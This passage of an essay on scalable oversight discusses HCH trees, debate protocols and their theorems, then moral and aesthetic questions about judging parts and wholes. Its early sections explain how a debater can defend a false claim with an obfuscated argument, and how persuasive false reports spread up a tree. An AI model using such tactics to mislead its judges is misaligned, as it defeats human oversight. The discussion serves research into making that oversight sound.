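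Asking for the weakest step doesn't help, because the critic has no reason to suspect one block more than another. If she picks one and someone searches it, the block will be empty 999 times out of 1,000, and the argument will look stronger. The author couldn't identify the faulty block even if he wanted to confess, and copies of the critic would spread their votes evenly over the blocks. Each block would also be far too large to search in practice, and dividing the blocks further would lower the chance of picking the right one.

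The critic can say that some step must be wrong, because the number failed a test for primes. The author can reply that the critic's test rests on a long proof, and that some step of that proof must be wrong. A judge who samples a few steps of each argument will find no errors in the honest one, and almost always none in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, since the judge could learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one means little. They were more worried about a general method for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The debater can split each claim again using a new statement, and after ten rounds he has 1,024 claims with one mistake among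 them. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied. The evidence is thin, though, because they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

An obfuscated argument has one mistake however long it is, unlike the book in the paradox of the preface, which accumulates mistakes as it gets longer. Dividing the argument into 1,000 steps instead of 100 therefore lowers the chance of error in each from 1% to 0.1%, and its author can get below any limit on that chance by dividing further. The critic's doubt also comes from outside the steps, in this case from the test for primes, so a node who sees only one block has no basis for the same doubt.

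These errors can occur even when everyone is honest. A person in HCH may split a question into subquestions that her copies can't really answer, and they may send back their best guesses. Barnes and Christiano saw no general way to tell the resulting tree of answers from a sound one without examining all of it.

### Persuasive messages

Wentworth's worry about persuasive messages applies even when mistakes are easy to find. He imagined somebody far down the tree who ignores her question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, followed by an argument. If the argument is compelling, the next reader passes the message up the tree. A huge tree produces many such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those that were best at getting people to pass them on.

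Persuasive false reports could spread quickly. As an invented example, suppose each reader receives ten reports and passes on the most persuasive, and one report in a thousand is false but more persuasive than any true one. About 1% of reports one level up are then of this kind, followed by about 10%, 63% and nearly 100% at the next three levels. Even if readers catch some of these reports, a small share still grows unless they catch more than nine in ten. Real nodes would usually combine answers to different questions instead of picking one, which should slow the spread. But a message that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others.

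Wei Dai's objection to the comparison with offices applies here too, since copies with shared aims have no incentive to claim credit or shift blame. Wentworth answered that people do some of these things by reflex. A copy who sincerely wants to help may still leave out evidence against her answer, avoid a test she expects it to fail, or blame a bad result on someone else's subquestion. Her report then looks stronger and gets passed on further.

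Nobody in the exchange offered a model or a measurement that could settle it. Wei Dai was also sceptical of HCH but thought Wentworth was too confident. Shah accepted that selection of this kind could become a major problem, but he saw no good real-world evidence that it is enough by itself to make teams useless. Wentworth guessed that copies of himself would watch for such messages and cope, but he wasn't sure, and he suspected that most people who expect the same of their own copies are wrong. He would have been much more hopeful if the copies could run experiments, which would give them a way to reject persuasive but false claims.

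*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. In its experiment, people and language models judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after reading an AI debate, and some judges also conferred in panels. When a panel's members were alike, minorities that started out right switched to the majority's view more often than minorities that started out wrong, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels the pattern reversed. HCH's copies are as alike as judges can be, although they send reports upwards instead of arguing until they agree.

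### Answers that reproduce themselves

Christiano had described a more extreme case when he defined considered judgment. Suppose an answer V is so disruptive that anyone who reads it also answers V, whatever question she was asked. If J returns V to every question, R[J] may do the same. Then J = R[J], and V counts as the person's considered judgment about everything. He thought this unlikely, because she can answer some questions directly and there may be no such V. He found milder versions more plausible. A person who searches through every possible answer may find one that is very persuasive but wrong, and if questions depend on each other in a circle, the effects of that answer could spread through them.

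He hoped that people could examine their reasoning in enough detail to remove errors faster than new ones arise. He compared this to computing with unreliable parts, where a correction step can add more errors than it fixes. Suppose each round of checking corrects half of the wrong answers but introduces new mistakes in 1% of all answers. The share of wrong answers then settles at about 2%, whatever it was at the start. But if each round corrects only one wrong answer in a thousand, roughly the odds of finding the bad block by picking at random, and new mistakes arise at the same rate as before, most answers in the tree will eventually be wrong.

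If scrutiny had not been enough, Christiano would have concentrated on well-founded questions, such as those about chess. Obfuscated arguments could still arise there, because they don't depend on circular reasoning.

### Whether sound steps make a sound whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, doubted that Christiano's plan to inspect single steps would work. As he understood it, people would check whether each step of an AI system's thinking was intelligent, aligned with their aims, and *corrigible*, meaning roughly that the system remains willing to be corrected. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who knew which properties of single steps add up to a safe and intelligent whole would already have solved the alignment problem and could build the safe system directly. He compared the plan to making an aeroplane by joining birds into larger and larger platforms, where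 adding birds won't help a builder who doesn't understand aerodynamics.

He also thought that written reasoning leaves out much of what makes people intelligent. Somebody who can reason aloud about the board game Go but can't learn from playing it lacks something important. The tree would therefore need steps such as "acquire an intuition for Go by playing", and an inspector who reads that step learns little about whether the intuition is good.

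Local checks can establish that a whole mathematical proof is valid. If every line follows from earlier ones, so does the conclusion, and a computer can check each line without understanding the whole proof. This works because logicians know exactly which property to check and why the whole proof has it when every step does, but nobody has a comparable account of what makes a step corrigible.

Yudkowsky expected another problem, that learned imitations of a person could do well on ordinary questions but go wrong on the unusual ones that a tree tends to produce when it searches hard for answers. Christiano replied that the training would include those questions too, so it could correct most mistakes. He thought it would be harder to rule out failures that nobody could recover from. His reply answers part of the worry about unreliable nodes, but it leaves open whether reliable nodes produce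 a reliable whole.

### What the debate theorems guarantee

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, a formal answer to obfuscated arguments. It requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win, since every step can be inspected. But the argument can be very long. If every question splits into ten and the tree has six levels of splits, the debaters have to write out a million final steps.

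*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to exploring only part of the tree, but gives the critic an easier job. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and together, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with that subclaim, and so on, until a person judges the last one. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, if she named the right direction.

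Bob can say that exactly one of the ten blocks contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each block is then 90% likely to be empty, but the chance that all ten are empty is zero. If Alice picks a block that is empty, Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that block and they repeat the process, he is wrong by about one point. She earns very little, because she doesn't know where his estimate is badly wrong.

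The theorem requires honest arguments to be *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of changing. The argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

In a tree with d levels, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice chooses, Bob has one that limits her average earnings to

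P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where he can make η smaller by using more computation. In the game as a whole, Alice therefore does best by answering nearly all questions correctly.

This result holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right outcome in each debate. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, so nobody could run the construction in practice. The main theorem was wrong until a revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability.

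*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of question. Alice commits to an answer for every subclaim. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and concludes that most do. If most don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so one random pick from them has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If she claims that only 50 papers support it, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive.

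If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d levels, one run of the debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 runs are enough to catch it with 99% probability. The full tree would have 99³, or nearly a million, final steps. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

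Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it has access only to human judgments and not to how people reach them. When ten steps must all hold at each of three levels, ρ is 10 and the chance of catching a mistake is 1 in 1,000, no better than picking one final step at random. The argument about the blocks has this form. A protocol that allows only a small ρ will reject it, along with every honest argument that has the same structure. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the person's work to one judgment, but the debaters would still have to work through the whole tree. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate's transcript, but its measure covers only the judge's reading, not the debaters' work in finding a flaw.

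Both theorems define a correct answer as the one reached when a person judges the final steps and the rules combine the results. This is the most important assumption for comparing the two verdicts. Under this definition, a debate can recover the complete tree's verdict with less work, but the proofs don't show that a reflective judge would agree with it.

Neither paper reports an experiment, and no one seems to have published a test of either protocol. Simpler debates have had mixed results. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Judges who questioned a single AI advocate did not improve. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. Each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words,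 which left little room for an obfuscated argument.

### Reading the whole argument

A reflective judge with years to spend could check all 1,000 steps, but so could a tree with enough nodes. She would have an advantage over the tree if she had a reason to reject the conclusion that didn't come from the steps. The test for primes provides one such reason. A physicist may have another if she has solved hundreds of similar problems and feels that this approach makes a simple question messy. Barnes and Christiano accepted that experts can be justifiably confident without being able to write an argument a layperson could check. They thought debate was probably a poor way to supervise this kind of knowledge, because the judge would have to take the expert's word for it.

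Prover-estimator debate leaves some room for a debater who knows that a conclusion is false but not where the mistake is, because Bob, the estimator, can give the conclusion a low probability without pointing to a step. In one of the physics debates, about a ball attached to a pole, a reader noticed that the honest debater had done much the same, spreading doubt evenly over the steps as if knowing only that the conclusion was false.

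A judge can read a whole argument and still miss an error, and mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. She can also reject a true conclusion because it seems wrong. For example, in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Many people are sure this is false when they first hear it, and the usual proof multiplies 22 fractions, each of which has to be right. A judge who trusted her first reaction would reject the proof, and so might a debate protocol that rules out arguments sensitive to an error in a single step.

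Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof-checking program could handle mathematical subclaims, leaving debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. A surprising conclusion that depends on a long chain of human judgments fits neither method well. The reflective judge may be equally uneasy whether the chain contains a hidden mistake or the conclusion is just unfamiliar.

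## Moral judgments about parts and wholes

On moral questions, a feeling that the conclusion is wrong is often the only evidence against it. No calculation can check a moral verdict the way the test for primes checks a number, and waiting ten years won't reveal whether the verdict was correct. Moral philosophers also disagree about whether the parts of a moral question can be judged separately.

### Adding up reasons

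The simplest way for a tree to reach a moral verdict is to give each consideration to a different node and add up the answers:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

Here vᵢ is how well an act does on consideration i, such as honesty or kindness, and wᵢ is how much that consideration matters. If V is positive, the reasons for the act outweigh the reasons against it.

In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling explains that this formula requires reasons to be *separable*. This means that whether a feature counts for or against an act, and how heavily, must not depend on which other reasons are present or how heavy they are. If reasons are separable, a node who knows only that an act would break a promise can report everything the promise contributes to the verdict. The formula also fits the common experience of feeling pulled in different directions by a hard choice.

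Keeling borrows an example from the philosopher John Horty to show what the formula can't represent. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but rain makes heat easier to bear. Suppose a runner should go out if the day is both hot and wet, or neither, and should otherwise stay at home. Let v₁ be 1 on a hot day and −1 on a cool one, and let v₂ be 1 on a wet day and −1 on a dry one. The total must be negative on a hot, dry day, so w₁ − w₂ < 0, and on a cool, wet day, so w₂ − w₁ < 0. Adding these gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. So even if two nodes have the correct values for heat and rain, no weights will give the right advice in every case.

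Keeling's own objection uses simpler cases. A witness should confirm that she saw the defendant plotting against the state only if this would be both honest and just, and it would be unjust if the state were illegitimate. A man who passes a homeless person should give him money either if he promised his grandmother that he would or if it would be kind. Suppose the two reasons in each case have equal weight, and a missing reason counts as much against the act as its presence would count in favour. One reason without the other then gives a total of zero in both cases. But the witness should keep quiet and the man should give, so any fixed rule for totals of zero gets one case wrong. Counting a missing reason as zero gives the right answer for the man but not for the witness.

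Keeling concludes that the additive model is inadequate as a theory of what people ought to do. The problem is less serious for a tree, because the person at the top can read the question and decide whether it takes one reason or two. But she then adds something to the verdict that isn't in any of the nodes' weights.

### Where the extra value comes from

In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics," the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore warned against calculating the value of a whole by adding up the values of its parts. For example, a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and being aware of something often has little value, but being aware of a beautiful object has great value. Moore called a whole *organic* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

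Suppose, with invented numbers, that a painting in a locked vault is worth 1, the experience of looking at a blank wall is worth 1, and the experience of looking at the painting is worth 50. Moore thought that a part keeps exactly the same value when it enters a whole. So if one node values the painting at 1 and another values the bare experience at 1, both are right, and the remaining 48 belongs to neither part.

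Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, raises the same question about the days of a life. Many people would much rather have a life that rises from misery to contentment than one with the same days in the opposite order. A tree with one node per day would give both lives the same total rating, which would be correct on the simplest view, that a life is worth the sum of its days. The person combining the ratings could add something for the direction of the life, provided that the reports are dated and she thinks to look at their order.

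Jonathan Dancy, the best-known critic of moral principles, holds that the same part can count differently in different wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates his view with the example of a funny remark. The fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may no longer be a reason to make it. Humour may count only if the audience is receptive, and it may count for more if the mood is too sombre. The view that reasons depend on context is called *holism*. Dancy uses it to support *particularism*, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles.

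A node can judge whether the remark is funny without knowing who will hear it, but she can't judge how strongly the humour counts in favour of making it. If Moore is right, the nodes can value the parts correctly, but somebody has to add what the whole contributes. If Dancy is right, a node who sees only one feature can't know what it contributes, so the problem arises before anyone combines the answers.

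### Learning weights from matched pairs

Someone still has to set the weights in the formula. An obvious method is to show a node two cases that differ in only one feature, ask which is worse, and use her answer wherever that feature appears. Philosophers often argue this way too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases that James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought Smith behaves no worse than Jones and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

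Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that this inference assumes the additive formula, in which each feature makes a fixed contribution to a sum. Under that formula, a feature that makes no difference in one matched pair makes no difference in any. But someone could describe another equally well-matched pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If the method were sound, the two pairs together would prove both that killing is worse and that it isn't. Kagan also asked why moral considerations should add rather than, say, multiply. In a product, doubling one factor changes nothing when another factor is zero, and a great deal when the other factor is large.

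Rachels's bath example may not show what he thought it did. Frances Kamm asks whether it would be permissible to kill each man if this would bring the child back to life. She thinks it would be for Smith but not for Jones, which implies that the cases differ. Warren Quinn argued that killing is harder to justify than letting die, although the two may be equally bad when unjustified. On his view, the node's answer about Smith and Jones could be correct, but the person setting the weights would still be wrong to use it in a case where the killing might be justified.

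### What the replies cost a tree

Defenders of decomposition have several replies, and it helps to test them on one example. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) uses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. The numbers here are invented.

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 4 |
| Vicious | −3 | 1 |

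Happiness adds 6 in the first row and takes away 4 in the second, so no fixed weight for happiness will do. One remedy is to add an *interaction term*, which depends on two considerations together. Let g be 1 for a virtuous person and −1 for a vicious one, and let h be 1 for a happy person and −1 for an unhappy one. Then

V = 3 + 4g + 0.5h + 2.5gh

gives all four values. The last term is the interaction, and a node can estimate it only if she considers virtue and happiness together.

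Ten considerations form 45 pairs, which a tree could easily handle, but 1,013 groups of two or more. Twenty form more than a million such groups. A node assigned to a large group also has to take in nearly all the considerations, and the node assigned to all of them is in the reflective judge's position. The remedy therefore takes little work only if few considerations interact and someone knows which ones.

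Particularists would say that no finite list of such terms is enough. Selim Berker replied in 2007 that this leaves them without a clear idea of what a reason is. A reason is supposed to count in favour of something, and he argued that this phrase means little unless reasons combine into a verdict in some way that can be expressed. If he is right, particularists can't reject every formula and go on talking about reasons as before. The person at the top would still need to know what the formula is.

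Another reply is that the critics have misidentified the reasons. In one of Keeling's examples, a bomb will go off if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in different positions. Both are up, and at midnight a villain in each city will try to get past guards and flip the local switch. People should panic if exactly one villain succeeds. No weights on the two villains' successes give this result. A defender of the formula can say that the reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, and that neither villain's success is a reason by itself. But a node in London who sees the local villain get past the guards can't tell whether that reason exists until she hears from Chicago.

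Brown shows how far redescription can go. Almost any way of valuing wholes becomes additive with a suitable choice of parts. For the table above, the parts can be four statements, each of which rules out one combination:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| She isn't both virtuous and happy | −6 |
| She isn't both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| She isn't both vicious and happy | 7 |
| She isn't both vicious and unhappy | 3 |

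The last three statements are true of someone who is virtuous and happy, and their values add up to 10. The other combinations work out in the same way. But nobody could have found these values locally. One can judge what "she isn't both virtuous and happy" is worth only by working backwards from the values in the first table, and anyone who has those values no longer needs the tree. Brown concludes that additivity matters only when the parts can exist by themselves, as the pedal of a bicycle can. Those are also the parts that a node could sensibly value.

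A third group of defenders accept that reasons depend on context but think this dependence follows rules. Kant arguably held such a view, since he thought happiness counted only when it was consistent with the moral law. Brad Hooker argues that Dancy's distinction between reasons and the conditions that enable them is unnecessary, and that even if it is sound, particularism doesn't follow from it. Hooker and others would include the conditions in the reason, so the reason to make the remark would be that it is funny, inoffensive and welcome to its audience. A critic can answer that a reason this detailed may seldom apply to more than one case.

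This reply is the most useful for a tree because it suggests what a node should report. Instead of giving a single weight, the person at a node could say that the joke counts 2 in favor if the audience is receptive and 5 against if it would hurt someone. The person combining the answers then looks up which condition holds. A report that covers every combination of three yes-or-no conditions has eight lines, but one that covers ten conditions has 1,024. Somebody also has to write down the conditions in advance, as in the manual that William Saunders imagined Alice's team writing. John McDowell, whose work influenced the particularists, thought that a good person knows what to do by seeing situations in a certain way, without applying universal principles. Generalists reply that a fluent speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. But people spoke grammatically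 long before anyone wrote down the rules, and a tree can use only rules that somebody has written down or that the person at a node already knows how to apply.

### Twenty small improvements

These objections concern single acts and lives, while Derek Parfit's *mere addition paradox*, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns whole populations. It can arise in a tree that only compares two options at a time. In this version with small numbers, each person's wellbeing has a score, and a life with any score above zero is worth living.

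| Population | First group | Second group | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 10 | nobody | 100 | 10 |
| A+ | 10 people at 10 | 10 people at 4 | 140 | 7 |
| B | 10 people at 8 | 10 people at 8 | 160 | 8 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off, and ten more people whose lives are worth living. It seems no worse than A. The lecture notes *How many people should there be?* compare A+ to Europe and America before Europeans knew that America existed, and A to a world in which nobody had ever reached America. It is hard to see how the Americans' existence could have made the world worse. B has as many people as A+, with higher average well-being and no inequality, so B seems better than A+. It appears to follow that B is at least as good as A, although everyone in B is worse off than anyone in A.

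The same two steps apply to B. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's score by a fifth. After twenty rounds there are about 10.5 million people, each with a score just above 0.1. Parfit called such a population Z, and he called the claim that Z is better than A the Repugnant Conclusion. Many people who accept each step reject this conclusion when they compare A and Z directly.

A tree would need forty comparisons to get from A to Z, and the nodes might accept all of them. The paradox needs only a few principles, which Rocché lists in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*: adding people with good lives makes a population no worse, a more equal population of the same size with a higher average is better, and "better than" is transitive, meaning that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. These principles are in plain view,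 unlike the one false step hidden among a thousand in an obfuscated argument. Because all forty nodes would rely on them, the nodes' agreement is hardly stronger evidence than one person's.

Michael Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008). He argues that worthwhile lives are good and that more of them are better. On his view, the conclusion assembled from local answers is correct, and the judge should learn to distrust her reaction to Z.

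Others reject a step, for example by saying that A+ is worse than A because it contains inequality. Parfit thought that this inequality is a bad feature but doesn't make A+ worse than A, because it comes only from adding people. Dancy, in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, asks how both claims can be true. *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness* (Qizilbash 2007) develops another response that Parfit had suggested, that two populations may be *on a par*, so that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. "At least as good as" can then remain transitive even though "on a par" isn't. For example, B may be on a par with A, and the next population on a par with B, while A is better than the one after that. The tree can't use this response if its nodes can answer only "better", "worse" or "equal". If they may also answer "on a par", the person at the top can't use a string of such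 answers to compare A with Z.

Larry Temkin explored a more radical response in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987), using the paradox to argue that "better than" may not be transitive. *Is equality essentially comparative?* (Weber, 2007) traces the argument to the view that the same inequality can matter differently depending on the alternative. The inequality in A+ seems harmless compared with A, because removing it would mean that ten people never existed. It seems bad compared with B, where the same number of people are equal and better off on average. Weber rejects this view of equality and therefore rejects the argument.

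If Temkin is right, comparing options two at a time can produce any answer, depending on the order of the comparisons, even if every node is right. Suppose A+ beats A, B beats A+, and A beats B. In a knockout tournament like the one for the house buyer's neighbourhoods, whichever population sits out the first round wins. The reflective judge would see the cycle if she looked at all three populations together, but she still wouldn't have a best option, because each population is worse than one of the others.

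### Whether anyone can picture ten million lives

Before the judge overrules the tree, she should consider how well she can respond to numbers this large. In a survey published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Separate groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were at risk, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The last group was told of a hundred times as many birds as the first but would pay only a tenth more on average, an effect psychologists call *scope insensitivity*.

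If people picture one oil-soaked bird and pay to save it, they may also picture one drab life when they think about Z, and give little weight to the fact that it contains ten million. The judge might then have reacted in much the same way if Z had contained ten thousand people or ten billion. That would make the reaction poor evidence about a question in which the number of people is half of what matters.

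But each person in the survey saw only one number, as a node might. People who saw all three would probably have offered more for more birds, if only to be consistent. The survey is therefore at least as much a warning about local judgments as about holistic ones. A tree could avoid the problem by having a node multiply the number of people by their average wellbeing. But this assumes that the value of a population is the sum of the values of its lives, which someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion may well deny.

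The judge can test her reaction by starting with populations small enough to picture. After four rounds, the choice is between 10 people at 10 and 160 people at about 4. If she already prefers A, difficulty with large numbers can't fully explain her preference, and the tree's defenders have to answer her objection. If she objects only when the population reaches the millions and each life is barely worth living, she may not be grasping the number. She may also be picturing a life at 0.1 as a miserable one, although by definition the person living it has more reason to be glad of it than not.

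## Aesthetic judgment

People can argue about Parfit's populations from a written description, because the example consists only of numbers. But someone who has read a description of a painting that gives its measurements, the position of every figure and the name of every colour may still not know whether it is any good, and many philosophers think she has no right to an opinion until she has looked at it. If they are right, aesthetic judgment is the hardest case for a tree, because the people in a tree mostly work from each other's reports.

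### Why a description is not enough

The classic argument is in *Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959), which divides remarks about art into two kinds. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a picture uses pale colours or that a play takes place in a single day. Seeing that a picture is balanced, elegant or delicate takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things, not a set of likings. The qualities that require taste depend on the plainer features, so a vase may be delicate because of its pale pink, its curve and its light mottling. But Sibley argues that no list of plain features guarantees delicacy.

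He meant that no list of the vase's other features could establish that it is delicate, which is a stronger claim than that delicacy, unlike a square, has no strict definition. Intelligence has no strict definition either, but the evidence for it adds up. Being good at chess can only count in favour of a person's intelligence, and if she also masters facts quickly and solves hard problems, at some point nobody can deny that she is intelligent. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something such as fraud or duress cancels it, so a lawyer who knows that nothing did can conclude that there is one. Pale colours, slimness and gentle curves don't support a conclusion about the vase in either of these ways, because they are as typical of insipid things as of delicate ones.

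The same feature can also have opposite effects in different works. A regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous, and the shade that makes one picture delicate may spoil another. Dancy's example of the funny remark raises a similar problem, but that one is easier to fix, because a node judging the remark could at least list some conditions under which its humour counts. Sibley thought no such list would work for delicacy, even with a sample of every shade and curve, because the quality depends on one particular combination and a slight change might destroy it.

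He did allow exceptions. A painting made up only of a few bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground can't be garish. Thinner glass is sometimes more delicate, other things being equal, and a gruesome enough description of a face may prove that the face is ugly. A tree could therefore rule out some candidates from descriptions alone, but could rarely confirm that one was good.

Sibley also imagined a man without taste who hides this by working out rules from the things other people call delicate. He often says the right thing, but a small change in an object can ruin his calculations without warning. Nodes given only lists of features would be in his position. Sibley objected mainly that the man guesses that things are delicate without ever seeing that they are. Someone who wants a usable verdict may care more about how often he guesses correctly, which she can't learn from an argument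 about what "delicate" means.

### Taking someone else's word for it

A node who can't work out whether a novel is elegant could ask someone who has read it, but the *acquaintance principle*, which the philosopher Richard Wollheim named in 1980, seems to forbid this. It holds that judgments of aesthetic value, unlike moral judgments, "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and can pass from one person to another only within very narrow limits. Kant had already written in 1790 that if a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it won't make him truly agree. A tree would offer him testimony of this kind.

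If Sibley and Wollheim are both right, a person at a node who receives only a report about a novel can't judge whether it is elegant, because neither facts about its plot and sentences nor another reader's word can settle that. The person at the top has the same problem, since she also receives only reports. She could read the novel herself, but her verdict would then be holistic.

The tree could still help the person at the top read a work. Nanay, in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, asks why anyone reads film critics if nothing they say can justify one's own judgment of the film. One answer, which Sibley discusses, is that critics point things out. A critic who mentions how the lines of a picture converge may help others see its unity for themselves. Nodes could do the same for the person at the top, if she then looks at the picture.

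The principle threatens a tree whose purpose is to reach a verdict only if it means that reports of beauty can't give knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) separates philosophers who hold this view from those who think that reports can give knowledge, but that people shouldn't form aesthetic beliefs in this way. C. Thi Nguyen, for example, thinks that people mainly value art for the activity of judging it, so relying on someone else's verdict is like running a marathon by taking a taxi to the finish. But a museum that has to choose among ten thousand pictures in a week may be glad to rely on someone else's verdicts.

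The acquaintance principle, which holds that aesthetic judgment requires first-hand experience of the object, is hard to defend. One argument for it is that nobody can fully understand "this is beautiful" without experiencing that particular beauty. Malcolm Budd replied that people understand "this is green" without having seen the particular shade. Livingston (2003), in *On an apparent truism in aesthetics*, discusses whether someone can judge a work from a description or a substitute, such as a good photograph. Some critics cite conceptual art, though Sauchelli, in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, argues that these counterexamples fail. Tooming (2026) describes even the meaning of the principle as highly contentious.

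There are also ordinary reasons to distrust reports about art. Aaron Meskin argues that people are often insincere about art, out of snobbery, or lack the education to judge it. And if a listener has agreed with a critic in the past, that shows their tastes are similar, not that either has good taste.

Copies of one person avoid some of these problems because they have the same taste and little reason to impress each other. If a copy reports that a picture is beautiful, the person at the top of the tree has excellent evidence that she would find it beautiful too. The copy's verdict may still differ from the reflective judge's, because years of looking at pictures could change the judge's taste. A copy can also report a verdict on the picture as a whole only if she has seen all of it, so two copies who each saw half have no such verdict to pass on.

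### Beardsley's three criteria

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that critics' reasons are more general than this suggests. On his view, unity, complexity and intensity always count in a work's favour. More of one makes the work better, as long as it doesn't reduce either of the others. Other features count only through their effect on these three, so a regular metre can be a merit in a poem it makes more intense and a fault in one it makes dull.

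A node would need taste to apply these three criteria, even though they look like a rubric. "Unified" is one of Sibley's examples of a word that people can't apply by rule, and nobody can tell how unified a novel is from one chapter. Beardsley was concerned with how qualities such as unity support a verdict on the work, and Sibley with the earlier step from plain features to those qualities, so their views can largely be combined. The eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson faced a similar difficulty when he explained beauty as a proper ratio of uniformity to variety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear whether someone without aesthetic judgment could recognize the proper ratio.

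Even reliable scores on the three criteria wouldn't be enough to rank many pairs of poems. Suppose poem A scores 8 for unity, 3 for complexity and 5 for intensity. It beats a poem that scores 7, 3 and 5, but the scores alone don't determine whether it beats one that scores 5, 7 and 5. If the three scores were unrelated and never tied, one poem would score higher on all three in only a quarter of pairs. The true share is probably lower, since a more complex poem is harder to unify. For the other pairs, someone has to decide how much unity a gain in complexity is worth, and she may have to read both poems to do so.

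### Jams and courses

Psychologists have tested a related worry, that people choose worse when they try to explain what they like. In the first experiment in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45 in the magazine *Consumer Reports*, which used seven trained tasters, according to JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote down why they had chosen their university subject.

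The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks discuss the results in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 in the group that gave no reasons for its preferences, but at only 0.11 in the group that did.

In the second experiment, 243 students chose from Wilson and Schooler's list of nine psychology courses. The "experts" were students who had already taken the courses and rated them. Some participants analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with the experts' opinions than the choices of students who did neither. Rating all the attributes seemed to make the courses look more alike.

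Newell and Shanks think people have concluded too much from the jam experiment. The students' reasons closely matched their ratings, perhaps because they thought the researchers would check them for consistency. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have forgotten or confused some tastes. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to show much.

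Newell and Shanks report no attempt to repeat the jam experiment with more people. They do describe evidence against a stronger claim, that people choose better when distracted from thinking about the choice at all. In one well-known study, 60% of participants picked the best of four imaginary cars after a distraction, compared with 25% after deliberating. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated, were distracted or answered at once. Deliberation did no harm in that experiment, but the task suited deliberation because the best car was simply the one with the best list of attributes.

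### Posters three weeks later

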